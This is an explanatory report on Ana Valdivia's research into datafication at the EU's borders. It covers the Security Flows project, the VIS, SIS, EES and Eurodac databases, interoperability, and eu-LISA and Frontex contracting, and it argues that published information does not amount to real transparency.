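# Ana Valdivia's research on datafication and algorithms at the EU's borders

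## Valdivia, the Security Flows project and the EU's border databases

Ana Valdivia is a mathematician and computer scientist who studies how governments use data and algorithms. Her work on the European Union's borders covers the central databases in which European countries record asylum seekers, visa applicants and travellers, and the companies that build them. She also studies biometrics, the software that compares fingerprints or faces to decide whether two records belong to the same person. She and her co-authors argue that the EU publishes a lot about these systems without making them understandable, and that making biometrics fairer is the wrong remedy.

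Valdivia came to the subject from a technical background. Her King's College London staff profile, *Ana Valdivia*, lists a mathematics degree from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and a doctorate in machine learning and natural language processing from Granada, received in February 2019. For her doctorate, she examined programs that try to extract the opinion a text expresses and found strong inconsistencies in them. She also worked as a data scientist in the private sector before King's hired her as a research associate in its Department of War Studies. She now lectures at the Oxford Internet Institute, where her research has moved on to the supply chains of artificial intelligence, from mines to electronic waste dumps, according to the University of Oxford's page *Dr Ana Valdivia*.

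Valdivia did her border research at King's, on a project called Security Flows. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, is titled *Enacting border security in the digital age* and lists three of her papers among the project's publications. *How fair can we go in machine learning?* (2021) is a technical study of the limits of accuracy and fairness. *Neither opaque nor transparent* (2022) sets out a method for investigating border systems, and *There is an elephant in the room* (2022) criticises the use of fairness in biometrics.

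### The Security Flows project

Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics at King's College London, led Security Flows on a five-year grant from the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research. The project was about datafication, which the university's *Security Flows* defines as "transforming our everyday lives into quantifiable digital data". At a border, this means turning people, movements and events into data that officials can store, compare and analyse. For example, they record a person who has crossed the sea in a boat as a set of fingerprints, a date and a country code.

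CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* lists four aims for the project. It questioned the idea that data automatically leads to knowledge, since data can also obscure and disorient. It tried to develop a method for observing data as it moves. It asked which actors, including migrants, gain or lose power as data collection grows. It also examined what happens to data protection, accountability and rights for both citizens and non-citizens.

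Using a method called "following the data", Aradau's team tried to trace what happened to data as people travelled the Eastern, Central and Western Mediterranean routes, with research in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Earlier scholars had mostly studied a single institution or database. According to CORDIS's *Why more data is not the panacea for border security*, researchers accompanied lawyers and aid organisations in their daily work, interviewed border authorities and migrants, and read court cases, policy guidelines and training materials. Valdivia's role was to develop digital methods for finding out which algorithmic systems the authorities had put in place.

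The team found a much messier system than the official picture of fast, precise data. Aradau spoke of "fragmentation, interruption, gaps, miscommunications and failures". Authorities often did not collect data, did not share it, or shared it in a form the recipient could not read. Some of it was on paper and hard to combine with digital records. Even fingerprints could be stored as separate records in a national police system and the EU's asylum database.

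Two of the project's ideas come from this. "Non-knowledge" covers the errors, doubts and ignorance that circulate along with data. For example, an official with two conflicting records has more data but no better idea of who the person is. "Invisible data work" is the unpaid and uncounted labour of gathering, managing and presenting data. The system imposes this work on migrants, who often lack the tools and help to do it.

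Both CORDIS texts are the project's own account of its work, and neither gives an error rate. Interviews and observation are good at showing how data exchanges break down, but poor at showing how often. The findings are therefore evidence against the assumption that more data means more knowledge, but they don't establish that the databases are often wrong. Aradau still drew on them to demand assemblies of experts and citizens to judge whether a system is necessary, an honest count of the resources it takes, and better oversight of dealings between EU agencies and private companies.

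### Four databases

Travellers can normally cross borders between the 29 European countries in the Schengen area without checks. What one country knows about an arrival therefore matters to all the others, so the EU pools their records. The EU agency eu-LISA runs the central databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing, which private firms have largely built under contract.

The Visa Information System (VIS) covers people who need a visa. A consulate takes the applicant's photograph and fingerprints and stores them with the application and the decision. Other consulates search the VIS when the same person applies again, and border guards search it when the traveller arrives. A match can confirm that the traveller is the person who obtained the visa, or reveal an earlier refusal. A VIS record can also affect an asylum claim, because the country that issued the visa may have to handle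 it. The VIS held 51.2 million visa requests in 2024, according to eu-LISA's *Future of EU Border Management*.

The Schengen Information System (SIS) works more like a shared wanted list. Police and other authorities enter alerts on people (suspects, missing persons, foreigners whom a country has banned from entry or ordered to leave) and on objects such as stolen cars and passports. Each alert includes the action an officer should take if there is a match, such as arresting the person, refusing entry or seizing the car. According to eu-LISA, the SIS held 93 million alerts in 2024 and authorities searched it 15 billion times. Machines such as licence-plate scanners run most of the searches, and fewer than one search in a thousand uses biometrics.

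The newest of the four is the Entry/Exit System (EES), which covers most non-EU nationals on short stays, whether or not they need a visa. According to the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System (EES)* (2026), it records each traveller's name, travel document, fingerprints and facial image, the date and place of each entry and exit, and any refusals of entry. Border guards use it to check travellers against their records, and visa and immigration authorities can also consult it. The system replaces passport stamps with dated records, so it can automatically flag anyone who stays too long.

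eu-LISA published no figures on overstayers for the first quarter of 2026 because the Entry/Exit System (EES) did not yet contain all entries and exits. There were 19,985 refusals of entry in that quarter. The Connexion's *What reasons might lead to entry refusal from EES system?* reports that the most common reason, in 7,202 cases, was that border guards were not convinced by the traveller's account of the purpose and conditions of the stay. The database only stored the guards' judgement in these cases.

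Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint database, has been running since 2003 and matters most for Valdivia's argument about biometrics. eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* describes it as it worked until June 2026. It kept the fingerprints of asylum seekers aged 14 or over for ten years. For people caught crossing an external border irregularly, it kept them for 18 months. Officials could also check the prints of someone found staying illegally against the database, without storing them. At the end of 2025 it held 7.1 million sets of prints, 6.8 million of them from asylum applications. Police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, may search it in cases of terrorism and other serious crime, but did so only 1,103 times in 2025, about 0.1% of the traffic.

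### From first registration to a match

Take a man of thirty who reaches Italy by sea in 2024, asks for asylum there, and travels on to Germany a year later.

Italian officials had to take his fingerprints and send them to Eurodac within 72 hours, a limit that the Université Côte d'Azur notes in its comparison of the old and new rules. His sex went with them, along with the country and place of the application, the dates and a reference number. His name did not. If the prints were too poor to compare, the central system sent them back and Italy had to submit them again. In 2025 this happened to 27,481 sets, or 3%. (That figure measures the quality of the prints. It says nothing about how often the system declares a match between two different people.)

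When the man applied for asylum again in Germany, officials took a new set of his fingerprints. Eurodac automatically compared them with stored sets from asylum applications and irregular crossings, and returned what eu-LISA calls a "foreign hit", a match with a record from another country. The system reported 210,471 such hits between asylum applications in 2025, compared with 686,054 sets of prints from new applicants. One applicant with records in several countries may produce several hits, so the number of hits is not a count of people. Even if the man had never applied in Italy, the record of his crossing could still have produced a match. New applicants' prints matched another country's record of an irregular crossing 67,478 times that year.

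On its own, a hit shows only that someone with these fingerprints was in Italy before. It has legal consequences because the Dublin rules make one country responsible for each asylum claim. Under those rules, family ties count first, then visas and residence permits, then the place of irregular entry. If no other criterion applies, the country where the person first applied is responsible. Germany could therefore ask Italy to take the man back instead of examining his reasons for fleeing, and could order his transfer if Italy agreed or let the deadline pass. The match had no bearing on whether he was a refugee, but it could determine which country decided that. A match may also be used later as evidence, as in an asylum appeal that depended partly on one from Eurodac.

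The law behind this example changed in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1351* (2024) repeals the Dublin III regulation with effect from 1 July 2026. A Commission statement, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Pact on Migration and Asylum enters into application on 12 June* (2026), gave 12 June as the starting date for the whole reform. The two dates conflict, but on either date, the new regulation now governs new claims.

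It keeps the basic idea. As EU Law Analysis' *The new EU asylum laws, part 6* (2024) explains, it amends the criteria for responsibility and the transfer process, and adds a "solidarity mechanism" for sharing the burden between countries. According to the European Parliament's summary, a country where someone lands after a rescue at sea stays responsible for 12 months, and one that rejects an applicant in a border procedure stays responsible for 15. For a person who has already applied elsewhere, a "take-back notification" replaces the slower request. In the example, Germany would now notify Italy instead of sending a request, which gives the match more weight and leaves less time to dispute it.

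Eurodac has changed more than the Dublin rules have. It was an index of fingerprints for sorting out asylum claims and is now closer to a general register of irregular migration. The European Parliament's *Eurodac Regulation* lists facial images, names, dates of birth and nationalities among the new data, and makes biometrics compulsory from the age of six. The system now also covers people who land after a rescue at sea, people resettled from abroad and people with temporary protection. The title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) now includes identifying people who are staying illegally as a purpose of the database.

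### Connecting the databases

The EU is also connecting these systems, which it calls interoperability. Three shared components started operating with the new Eurodac on 12 June 2026, according to eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation*. The European Search Portal lets an official query several databases at once. The Common Identity Repository holds identity data from these databases in one place. The shared Biometric Matching Service, which some writers call the Shared Biometric Matching System, compares fingerprints and faces across them. A fourth component, the Multiple-Identity Detector, is meant to find people who appear under different identities in different databases. eu-LISA was still working on Eurodac's link to it, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* (2026).

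The official case for linking the databases is that information gets lost when they are separate. This is a real problem, and Aradau's team saw plenty of gaps. But linking two records doesn't correct an error in either, and it gives more officials the chance to act on that error. Martins, Lidén and Jumbert (2022) studied Eurodac's facial data and the matching system from outside the King's project. In *Border security and the digitalisation of sovereignty*, they argue that interoperability also moves the border inward, because it makes border records useful to domestic police. The EES alone is expected to store the fingerprints and photographs of several hundred million travellers a year (*Roadmap for interoperability*, 2026).

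### Where the systems stand in late 2026

Marchandon and Ismail (2026) reported that the new Eurodac malfunctioned during a system update on the day the EU's migration pact launched, and that this affected several countries. Dutch immigration authorities said that the database had not been fully operational even before the malfunction. A Commission spokesperson said that technical glitches were normal for any new system and that countries were gradually connecting. A few days later, eu-LISA (2026) described the launch as the "first phase", and its board discussed Eurodac again in September.

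The EES took longer to launch. The original law required every country to start full operations at the same time, but not all of them reported that they were ready, so the European Union passed a regulation in 2025 to allow a start in stages. Operations began on 12 October 2025, and on 10 April 2026 eu-LISA's *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026) announced that all Schengen countries had the system at their external borders.

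The law let countries suspend some checks for 90 days after the full rollout, with a possible 60-day extension, as The International's *EU Entry/Exit System Set for April 9 Launch* explains. At the end of July, Rowland (2026) found in *EES biometrics still on hold at Dover crossing to France* that travellers through Dover, Eurotunnel and Eurostar were still giving no biometrics.

The period for suspensions ended on 6 September 2026, and Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, reported that the Commission had set no new deadline. Monitor's *Biometrija na mejah EU do nadaljnjega zamrznjena!* (2026) lists the nine as France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece, Malta, Portugal and Switzerland, which is not an EU member. It says they told Brussels that they would not enforce fingerprinting and facial recognition until the technology worked smoothly. Liang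 (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, likewise describes the permission as informal and indefinite. The legal basis for the delay is therefore unclear, and the Commission's page on the EES, dated April, calls the system fully operational. Airlines and airports were still pressing for changes in mid-October, when they put forward six proposals to cut delays (Liang, 2026, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*).

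ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, has also been delayed. These visitors will have to fill in an online form and pay €20 before travelling to 30 European countries. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) says that the system will check each application against EU databases including the VIS, the SIS and the EES. In February it still gave the last quarter of 2026 as the start date. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the official website later removed the date, and the Commission has since told Which? that it has not yet set a new one (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*).

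## What the contracts of eu-LISA and Frontex show

EU agencies publish the names of the companies they hire and the value of most contracts. In *Neither opaque nor transparent*, Valdivia, Aradau, Blanke and Perret used these records to study how the EU builds its digital borders. They compiled a dataset of the contracts awarded by eu-LISA and by Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, which works on border control, deportations and risk analysis. They analysed the companies as a network and closely read the tender documents, in which an agency describes what it wants to buy.

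More and more public documents showed which technologies the EU was buying, from whom and for how much. But few researchers had applied digital methods to them, and critical studies of borders mostly relied on qualitative and ethnographic work. The four authors wanted to avoid choosing between qualitative and quantitative methods, or between calling the system opaque and calling it transparent. They take a data feminist approach, which here means examining asymmetries of power and making the labour of coding visible. They aim to make datafication "intelligible".

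The figures below come from a related analysis that Jones, Valdivia and Kilpatrick (2022) wrote for Statewatch, an organisation that monitors civil liberties in Europe. They drew on the Security Flows project's work on the same two agencies.

### Where the money went

Between 2014 and 2020, the two agencies spent €1.9 billion on contracts with private companies, about €1.5 billion of it by eu-LISA and €434 million by Frontex. Spending rose sharply from 2017, which Jones and colleagues attribute to decisions EU governments made after the refugee arrivals of 2015. According to Biometric Update's *‘Datafication’ of EU borders and ballooning private-sector spending prompted by migrant crisis*, eu-LISA spent about five times as much in 2020 as in 2014. Frontex's spending peaked in 2019 at about seven times its 2014 level.

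eu-LISA signed relatively few contracts, but some were huge. The largest, in 2020, was a €300 million deal with two French companies, the biometrics firm Idemia and the IT firm Sopra Steria. They were to build the Shared Biometric Matching System, first for the EES and later for other databases. A group made up of Atos, IBM and Leonardo had won a €140 million contract in 2018 for other work on the EES. In 2016 Accenture, Atos and Morpho had agreed a €194 million contract to run and maintain the VIS.

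Frontex signed more contracts than eu-LISA, for smaller sums and more varied purposes. It spent over €100 million on aerial surveillance. Half of that went to Airbus and the Israeli arms company Elbit for drone flights over the sea, and another €14.5 million extended a contract with four aviation and technology firms. In 2021 Frontex committed a further €84 million to aerial surveillance, a sixth of its annual budget. Jones and colleagues argue that these flights locate boats in distress so that the Libyan coast guard can return the people on board to detention. The contracts show only that Frontex bought the flights, so this claim depends on other evidence.

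### How the companies are connected

In the network diagrams, each point is a company, and a line joins each pair of companies that applied together as a consortium or in the same tender. A dense cluster is therefore evidence of joint bidding, but not of high contract value. The €25 million contract for interpreters that Frontex awarded to six companies would produce fifteen lines, while the €300 million biometric contract produces only one.

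The rule about shared tenders may also connect competitors. EU agencies often use framework contracts, which set the terms and a maximum value for later orders, and sometimes appoint several rival suppliers under the same contract. For instance, eu-LISA's *Annual List of Contracts Signed in 2025* includes two groups under a single lot for monitoring and maintaining applications, one led by Accenture and the other by ARHS Developments.

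eu-LISA's contractor network has one main cluster, which contains the companies that won the database contracts, including Sopra Steria, Idemia, Atos, 3M Belgium and Gemalto Cogent. Frontex's network has several separate clusters, because a company that charters deportation flights has little reason to bid with one that supplies interpreters or drones. Frontex's contractors are spread across Europe, with a few military companies in Israel, Canada and the United States, while eu-LISA mostly contracts with subsidiaries in Belgium, France and Luxembourg.

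Because of mergers, the contracts involve fewer separate suppliers than company names. Atos owns Bull, Thales bought Gemalto Cogent, and Morpho became Idemia. Idemia is therefore a party to both the 2016 VIS contract, under a different name, and the 2020 biometric contract. A researcher who replaces each company's name with that of its current owner gets a smaller network.

This kind of work has to continue as companies change owners. A contract notice in TED (2020), the EU's online journal of public contracts, lists Everis Belgique as the leader of a consortium called Ecos. In eu-LISA's list for 2025, the leader of Ecos is NTT Data Belgique, at the same address in Brussels. A program that matched companies by name would count two firms. Someone has to notice the connection and decide how to record it, and this is the kind of labour that Valdivia and her co-authors want to make visible.

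### How counting rules change the picture

Jones and colleagues count consortia in two different ways. In one graphic they treat each consortium as a company of its own and credit its members with nothing. On their map, they credit every member with the full value of the contract, so the €194 million contract for the VIS appears as €582 million across three firms. The choice matters a lot for Atos, which took part in both this contract and the €140 million one for the EES:

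| Counting rule | Credited to Atos for the two contracts |
| --- | --- |
| The consortium counts as a separate company | €0 |
| Every member gets the full value | €334 million |
| The members get equal shares | €111 million |

The map is a reasonable guide to how much business a company has a part in, but adding up the companies' totals would count shared contracts more than once. Dividing each contract equally among its companies would avoid this, but the shares may not be accurate either. eu-LISA's *Annual List of Contracts Signed in 2020* splits that year's orders for maintaining the VIS, with €11.4 million going to Accenture, €8.9 million to Atos and nothing directly to Idemia. For the biometric contract, it names only Idemia and omits Sopra Steria.

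The value of a framework contract also differs from the value of the orders an agency places under it. eu-LISA ordered €76.1 million of work under the €300 million biometric contract in 2020. It ordered another €20.9 million in 2024, according to its *Annual List of Contracts Signed in 2024*, and €13.4 million in 2025. Jones and colleagues describe the €1.9 billion as spending, but they cite this contract at its full €300 million. If their totals also include it at full value, they overstate how much the agencies had ordered by the end of 2020.

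In an earlier study, *Profit and Protection in EU Markets for Border Control*, Lemberg-Pedersen and Hansen (2020) collected contracts from eu-LISA, Frontex and several EU research and space programmes. The largest eu-LISA contracts in their table are worth €54.8 million and €51.9 million, and both are for maintaining the VIS. They appear to be yearly orders under the contract that Jones and colleagues value at €194 million, which would explain how the figures can differ so much and still be accurate.

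Both studies still show that contracts were concentrated among a few companies. In the earlier study, the five largest eu-LISA contracts between 2013 and 2018 all went to combinations of Accenture, Atos, HP, Morpho and Safran. These were four corporate groups, since Morpho was then a subsidiary of Safran.

Lemberg-Pedersen and Hansen also looked at contacts that don't appear in a network of contracts. They compiled a second database of meetings between the European Commission and the main companies, and examined the industry roundtables that eu-LISA organises. At the roundtable of April 2019, six of the eleven invited speakers came from companies, including Idemia. Lemberg-Pedersen and Hansen argue that the companies help to define the problems that the EU later pays them to solve. Their evidence that companies had access to officials is good, but their evidence of influence is weaker, since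 it doesn't show that a particular meeting changed a tender. The register of Commission meetings was also incomplete, because companies registered voluntarily.

### Oligopoly and vendor lock-in

Jones and colleagues suggest that the market for the EU's border databases is an oligopoly, a market shared by a few sellers. eu-LISA's list for 2020 supports the claim that the market is concentrated. The orders it lists under the agency's own framework contracts add up to about €224 million, and €175 million of that, or 78%, fell under five contracts for the EES, the VIS, the SIS and Eurodac. A handful of corporate groups held all five. But this concentration doesn't prove that the companies kept others out or charged too much.

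A more specific charge is vendor lock-in, meaning that the agency has a reason to stay with the company that built a database even if another is cheaper or better. The first company knows the database's code, data formats and faults. A new supplier would have to learn these, and a botched handover could disrupt checks at every border. Jones and colleagues conclude that whenever a database needs an update or an extension, the contract is very likely to go to the companies that developed it.

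Lemberg-Pedersen and Hansen go further, arguing that the EU's choice of technology also constrains national governments, because they have to adapt their own systems to the central ones. An agency that relies on contractors for expertise may also lose the ability to tell technical advice from a sales pitch. IDEMIA's *Supporting the Schengen Area in protecting its external borders* (2025) gives some support to the point about national systems. It reports that nine countries have chosen the company to help them at their borders, though it doesn't show that they had no real alternative.

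Repeated awards to the same companies are consistent with lock-in, but they would also occur in a market where few companies can do the work. They are common even for services that seem easier to replace than a database. For example, three aviation companies that supply Frontex with surveillance flights won eight contracts between 2014 and 2020.

eu-LISA has also changed suppliers on an existing database. In 2014 a consortium of Atos, Accenture and HP had a €25 million contract to maintain the SIS. By 2020 the agency was ordering this work from Sopra Steria instead, for €38 million in that year alone. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, although the new supplier was no stranger. Steria, which became part of Sopra Steria, had worked on the current version of the SIS before it went live in 2013, seven years behind schedule, according to *Project Interoperability* (2020).

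Idemia responded to the Statewatch analysis through Biometric Update. A representative said that the company had won the €300 million contract in a competitive tender under EU rules, and that it complied with all regulations for public contracts. This would answer an accusation of favouritism or illegality, which Jones and colleagues had not made. An open, lawful tender can still attract only one serious bid, and the representative didn't say how many competitors Idemia had faced.

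Data on bids and prices could help distinguish the two explanations. If lock-in is the problem, several companies should compete to build a new database, but only the incumbent should bid to maintain it. The incumbent should also raise its prices, relative to what other governments pay for similar work, once the agency depends on it. If the problem is a shortage of capable companies, few companies should bid even for new systems, and the incumbent should sometimes lose to a rival.

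In 2020 eu-LISA received four bids for a framework contract on system design, according to TED. It received six for a €187 million software development contract (TED), but only two for the infrastructure contract that the Ecos consortium won. These were new contracts, so the low number for infrastructure suggests that few companies compete for that work.

Prices are harder to find. For example, TED's *Provision of legal services for eu-LISA* (2026), a notice for a small contract, gives the number of bids (three), the two winners, the maximum value and the weights for quality and price (70% and 30%). It doesn't name the losing bidder or give the prices offered.

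Some cases fit both explanations. In 2020 eu-LISA negotiated a €12 million contract with Unisys for IT support at its headquarters, after a tender produced no suitable bids. Unisys was already providing this support, so other companies may have stayed away because they expected it to win, or there may have been no other suitable company.

National contracts suggest that competition is limited but does exist. Idemia was the only bidder for a Belgian immigration contract, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia wins €7.5M immigration biometrics contract in Belgium*, but it lost a similar contract in Sweden to a subsidiary of Thales, one of the few groups behind the EU databases.

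### Orders and disputes since 2024

eu-LISA has changed how it contracts out work since the period that Jones and colleagues studied. It used to hire one consortium for each database. It now also divides work by function across all its databases, with separate contracts for design, development, infrastructure, testing and daily operations. eu-LISA said the change was meant to make contractors follow common standards and to help manage systems that depend on one another. It did not present the change as a remedy for lock-in, but the change should make it harder for one company to control every part of a database.

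Orders under eu-LISA's own framework contracts totalled about €235 million in 2025, close to the 2020 total, but their makeup was very different. Only two contracts for a specific database remained, one for the core of the EES and one for its biometric matching. Together they accounted for €29 million, or 12%. Consortia led by NTT Data received €96 million, or 41%.

The companies that built the databases no longer dominate the orders as they did, but the market is still concentrated, and several of them remain in it as members of the new consortia. Sopra Steria belongs to Ecos and shares another contract with Accenture and Eviden, which is part of Atos. Orders under that shared contract fell from €44.1 million in 2024 to €5.7 million in 2025, so one year's figures are a poor guide to a company's position.

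Both big EES contracts ran late. According to *Project Interoperability*, Idemia and Sopra Steria were supposed to finish the biometric system in two years. Biometric Update's *Idemia, Sopra Steria say biometric matching system ready for EES launch* (2025) reports that eu-LISA announced the system's launch in May 2025, nearly five years after the award.

The delays to the rest of the EES have led to a lawsuit. In November 2026, Stanciuc (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *EU sues IBM, Atos and Leonardo over border system delays* that the EU had sued the three companies. Kobie (2026), in *EU sues over delays to border control biometrics*, named eu-LISA as the claimant. Caribbean News Digital's *eu-LISA demanda a IBM, Atos y Leonardo por los retrasos reiterados* adds that the agency is suing in Estonia, and that the project's cost rose from €142 million to €212 million, plus about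 €40 million a year for maintenance. eu-LISA had also imposed financial penalties. The companies blame the pandemic and unrealistic deadlines.

eu-LISA went on ordering from this consortium while the project was late, for €34.0 million in 2024 and €15.4 million in 2025. A locked-in buyer would do this, but so might any buyer who was close to finishing a large project. The rise in cost is more telling, because an increase of almost half after the award is what lock-in predicts. How much it proves depends on whether the extra €70 million paid for additional work, for delays that the companies didn't cause, or for the same system at a higher price.

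## Why publishing more information is not enough

Throughout their analysis, Jones and colleagues ran into gaps like the unexplained rise in the cost of the EES. They call the EU's contracting "relatively transparent" but argue that this transparency "merely leads to a further level of opacity".

Jones and colleagues argue that anyone can look up the award notices, but that it takes some technical skill to work out from them who works for whom. They think most people would find the notices impossible to understand. Even a reader with the skill faces secrecy, because the contracts are confidential, many contractors subcontract work, and non-disclosure clauses stop staff from talking about their jobs. Someone who got past all this would still only know what an agency had bought. To understand why, they would need to know the policy behind the purchase, such as the EU's plans for deportations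 or for linking its databases.

Tenders also come late in the process, because governments and the European Parliament have usually settled the law, partly in closed meetings, before an agency writes one. The contract then turns the law into tasks, deadlines and budgets. Jones and colleagues found no room for rights or ethics in the public parts of the contracts. They were most struck by Frontex's requirements for help with deportations, which reduce people to a kind of cargo to be delivered to the right place at the right time and cost.

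Confidential contracts and unnamed subcontractors are reasons to publish more. If the notices are hard to read, someone can explain them, as Jones and colleagues did with their charts and maps. Timing is the harder problem, because even a clear contract comes after the decision to build the system.

### What an outsider can learn about the biometric contract

The 2020 contract for the Shared Biometric Matching System is a good test of how much is hidden. In 2021 Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked which contracts the EU had with Sopra Steria. eu-LISA's reply, *Written questions from MEP Patrick Breyer related to contracts for information systems* (2021), gives the date of signature (16 April 2020), the partners and the exact ceiling, €302.55 million. It also lists the 19 orders eu-LISA had placed by September 2021. They total €100.5 million and range from €23.6 million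 for software to €3,121.83 for cabling.

Much of this detail means little to a newcomer. Four of the orders, worth €6.0 million together, are for "VIS migration", which appears to mean moving the visa database's biometric records to the new engine and has nothing to do with migrants. If so, eu-LISA was preparing the engine for more than the EES from the first year. Another €2.25 million went on "USK licenses", which are not explained. One order is numbered 09/2022 in a letter from 2021, a mistake that a researcher copying the list into a dataset would have to notice.

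The companies publish some facts too. Sopra Steria announced that the contract would last four years, with an option to extend it, and that the system would cover more than 400 million people by 2022. For some tenders, eu-LISA publishes what it asked for as well as whom it chose. Its page for the main EES tender of 2017, *Framework Contract for the implementation and maintenance in working order*, includes an executive summary and the service requirements. An outsider can therefore learn a lot about what the agency wanted, but not the full terms it agreed with the companies or which subcontractors they used.

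The accuracy required of the EES is public. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets limits for two tasks. In verification, the system compares a traveller with one stored record. It may wrongly accept up to 0.05% of attempts by the wrong person, and at that setting it must miss fewer than 0.5% of genuine matches with fingerprints, or 1% with faces. In identification, the system searches the whole database. The limit for false positives is 0.1%, and the system must miss fewer than 1.5% of people who are in the database with fingerprints alone, or 1% with fingerprints and faces together.

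The 0.1% target is easy to misread because eu-LISA doesn't measure the error rate that the law defines. The law defines it as the proportion of returned matches that belong to someone else. eu-LISA instead takes a traveller whose identity the system has already verified, leaves that person's records out of the search, and checks whether the search still returns somebody. Suppose officials run 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database and 100 for people who are. An error rate of 0.1% on the first group produces ten false matches, alongside about 100 true ones. The system has met its target, but about one match in eleven is wrong.

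eu-LISA has to measure accuracy at least once a month, on data from real border crossings. The decision's rules on monitoring don't require it to publish the results. They tell an outsider how accurate the EES must be, which is not the same as how accurate it is. The decision also leaves the minimum quality of fingerprints and photographs to separate technical specifications.

The requirements for the shared engine are harder to find. The European Commission adopted them in August 2021, but its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875* (2025), which set the engine's start date, cites them only by internal document numbers. It cites other laws by their references in the EU's Official Journal, which suggests that these requirements never appeared there. Comments by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describe some of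 the draft. According to its *Formelle Bemerkungen des EDSB zur Durchführungsverordnung der Kommission zur Festlegung von Leistungsanforderungen* (2021), eu-LISA would have three years from the launch to assess whether the same accuracy values must apply across the shared service. If so, eu-LISA would set the values itself. The supervisor wanted the Commission to have a say in approving the values, because they affect the work of national authorities and other EU agencies.

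So the charge of secrecy is wrong about the accuracy the EU requires of the EES. It is stronger for the engine that is meant to serve all the databases, although the EU has published rules on data quality checks that cover this engine on EUR-Lex, its online law collection.

### Looking around the black box

All of this assumes that the important facts are inside the system and that someone could, in principle, get them out. Martina Tazzioli, who studies politics and technology, and Lucrezia Canzutti, who worked on Security Flows, reject this assumption in *Undoing the Migration Digital Black Box*. They object to the common description of border databases as a "black box", a device whose inner workings outsiders cannot see.

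Their first objection is that the "black box" metaphor makes border control look more coherent than it is. Police forces change their methods, equipment fails and countries refuse to share data, but the metaphor suggests a hidden archive that runs to a plan. Critics who use it may therefore repeat the authorities' own story of a seamless system. The second, practical objection is that researchers rarely get access, and even if the police agreed to explain their procedures, what they said could differ from what they did.

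France has been sending migrants back to Italy since 2015. The Italian police used to take two fingerprints from these people or none, and later began to take ten. Migrants and aid groups feared that ten prints meant an entry in Eurodac, which could lead to a return to Italy under the Dublin rules. Tazzioli and Canzutti tried to find out whether this was true or whether the prints stayed in AFIS, Italy's national fingerprint database.

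The police refused to give interviews, so the two researchers looked at the papers that migrants received after fingerprinting. With the help of Italian lawyers, they compared the papers from different places and asked migrants which procedures they had gone through. They then inferred where the data had gone:

| Situation | Paper the police handed over | Inferred destination of the prints |
| --- | --- | --- |
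| Slovenian border, person wants asylum | Invitation to police headquarters to formalise the claim | AFIS and Eurodac |
| Slovenian border, no stated wish for asylum | Expulsion order, or invitation to headquarters in Trieste | AFIS, but not Eurodac's category for irregular entry |
| French border, after a pushback | Invitation to headquarters in Turin to "define" the person's status | AFIS only |
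| Registration in Eurodac for irregular entry, as at reception centres for sea arrivals | Order to leave Italy within 7 or 14 days | Eurodac, with a record in the SIS |

The police had been using a portable device that checked two fingerprints against several databases without registering the person. Italy suspended the device because of software problems and rule changes, so officers went back to taking all ten prints. Italy also had a reason to keep people out of Eurodac, since an entry could make it responsible for their asylum claims.

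This is good research, and it answered a question that mattered to people deciding whether to travel on, but nobody saw the database entries. For the Slovenian border, Tazzioli and Canzutti reason that the prints could not have gone into the category for irregular entry because that category covers only the EU's external borders. This assumes that the police followed the rules, although the researchers themselves stress how uneven police practice is. A later asylum claim could test their inference. If Germany took the prints of someone with the Trieste paper and Eurodac returned an Italian record of irregular entry, the inference would be wrong for that person. They also couldn't establish why some people at the Slovenian border got expulsion orders and others got invitations. They presented their results as a snapshot of practice in 2022, and Eurodac's rules have changed since.

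Their criticism of the metaphor applies better to police practice than to contracts. No document in Brussels would have revealed that a broken device was the reason for the ten fingerprints. But "secret" is the right word for a signed contract, because it is a definite text that one side has and the public doesn't.

### What disclosure has achieved

In September 2019 Frontex advertised a contract worth up to €400,000 for monitoring social media. According to Chelioudakis (2026) in *Beyond the Border*, it wanted an analysis of the online activity of migrants, smugglers, diaspora communities and civil society groups, and a system to warn of developments that could affect migration. Journalists at Mediapart examined the tender, and the campaign groups Privacy International and Statewatch intervened. Privacy International asked Frontex for the legal basis for handling the personal data and pointed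 out that the law required a risk assessment. Frontex cancelled the tender in November.

Freedom of information requests played a similar part in the dispute over PeDRA, a Frontex programme for collecting personal data from migrants. The documents gave critics evidence of internal disagreements and irregularities behind the programme's unlawful expansion. After the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network published its findings in 2022, the European Parliament scrutinised the programme.

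EU law limits these requests by obliging an agency to refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm public security. Frontex has interpreted this rule broadly. For instance, it withheld a report on the crash of one of its drones after consulting the contractor, which opposed any disclosure.

Publicity also failed in a case much like the one from 2019. In February 2022 a researcher found a tender from the Greek coast guard on the website where Greek authorities must publish their decisions. The €726,000 project was to upgrade a computer room, and it included software to profile people on social media and predict migration. Homo Digitalis, the digital rights group that Chelioudakis directs, complained to the Greek data protection authority along with Privacy International and others. The authority opened an investigation that month. The coast guard went ahead anyway, received the software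 in March 2023 and made the last payment that November. In July 2026 it was still unclear whether anyone had used the software.

Both tenders were public, and campaigners understood them and objected under data protection law. Frontex backed down before signing a contract, while in Greece nobody stopped the purchase during the investigation. Publication let critics object, but the outcome depended on whether the buyer backed down or a regulator acted in time.

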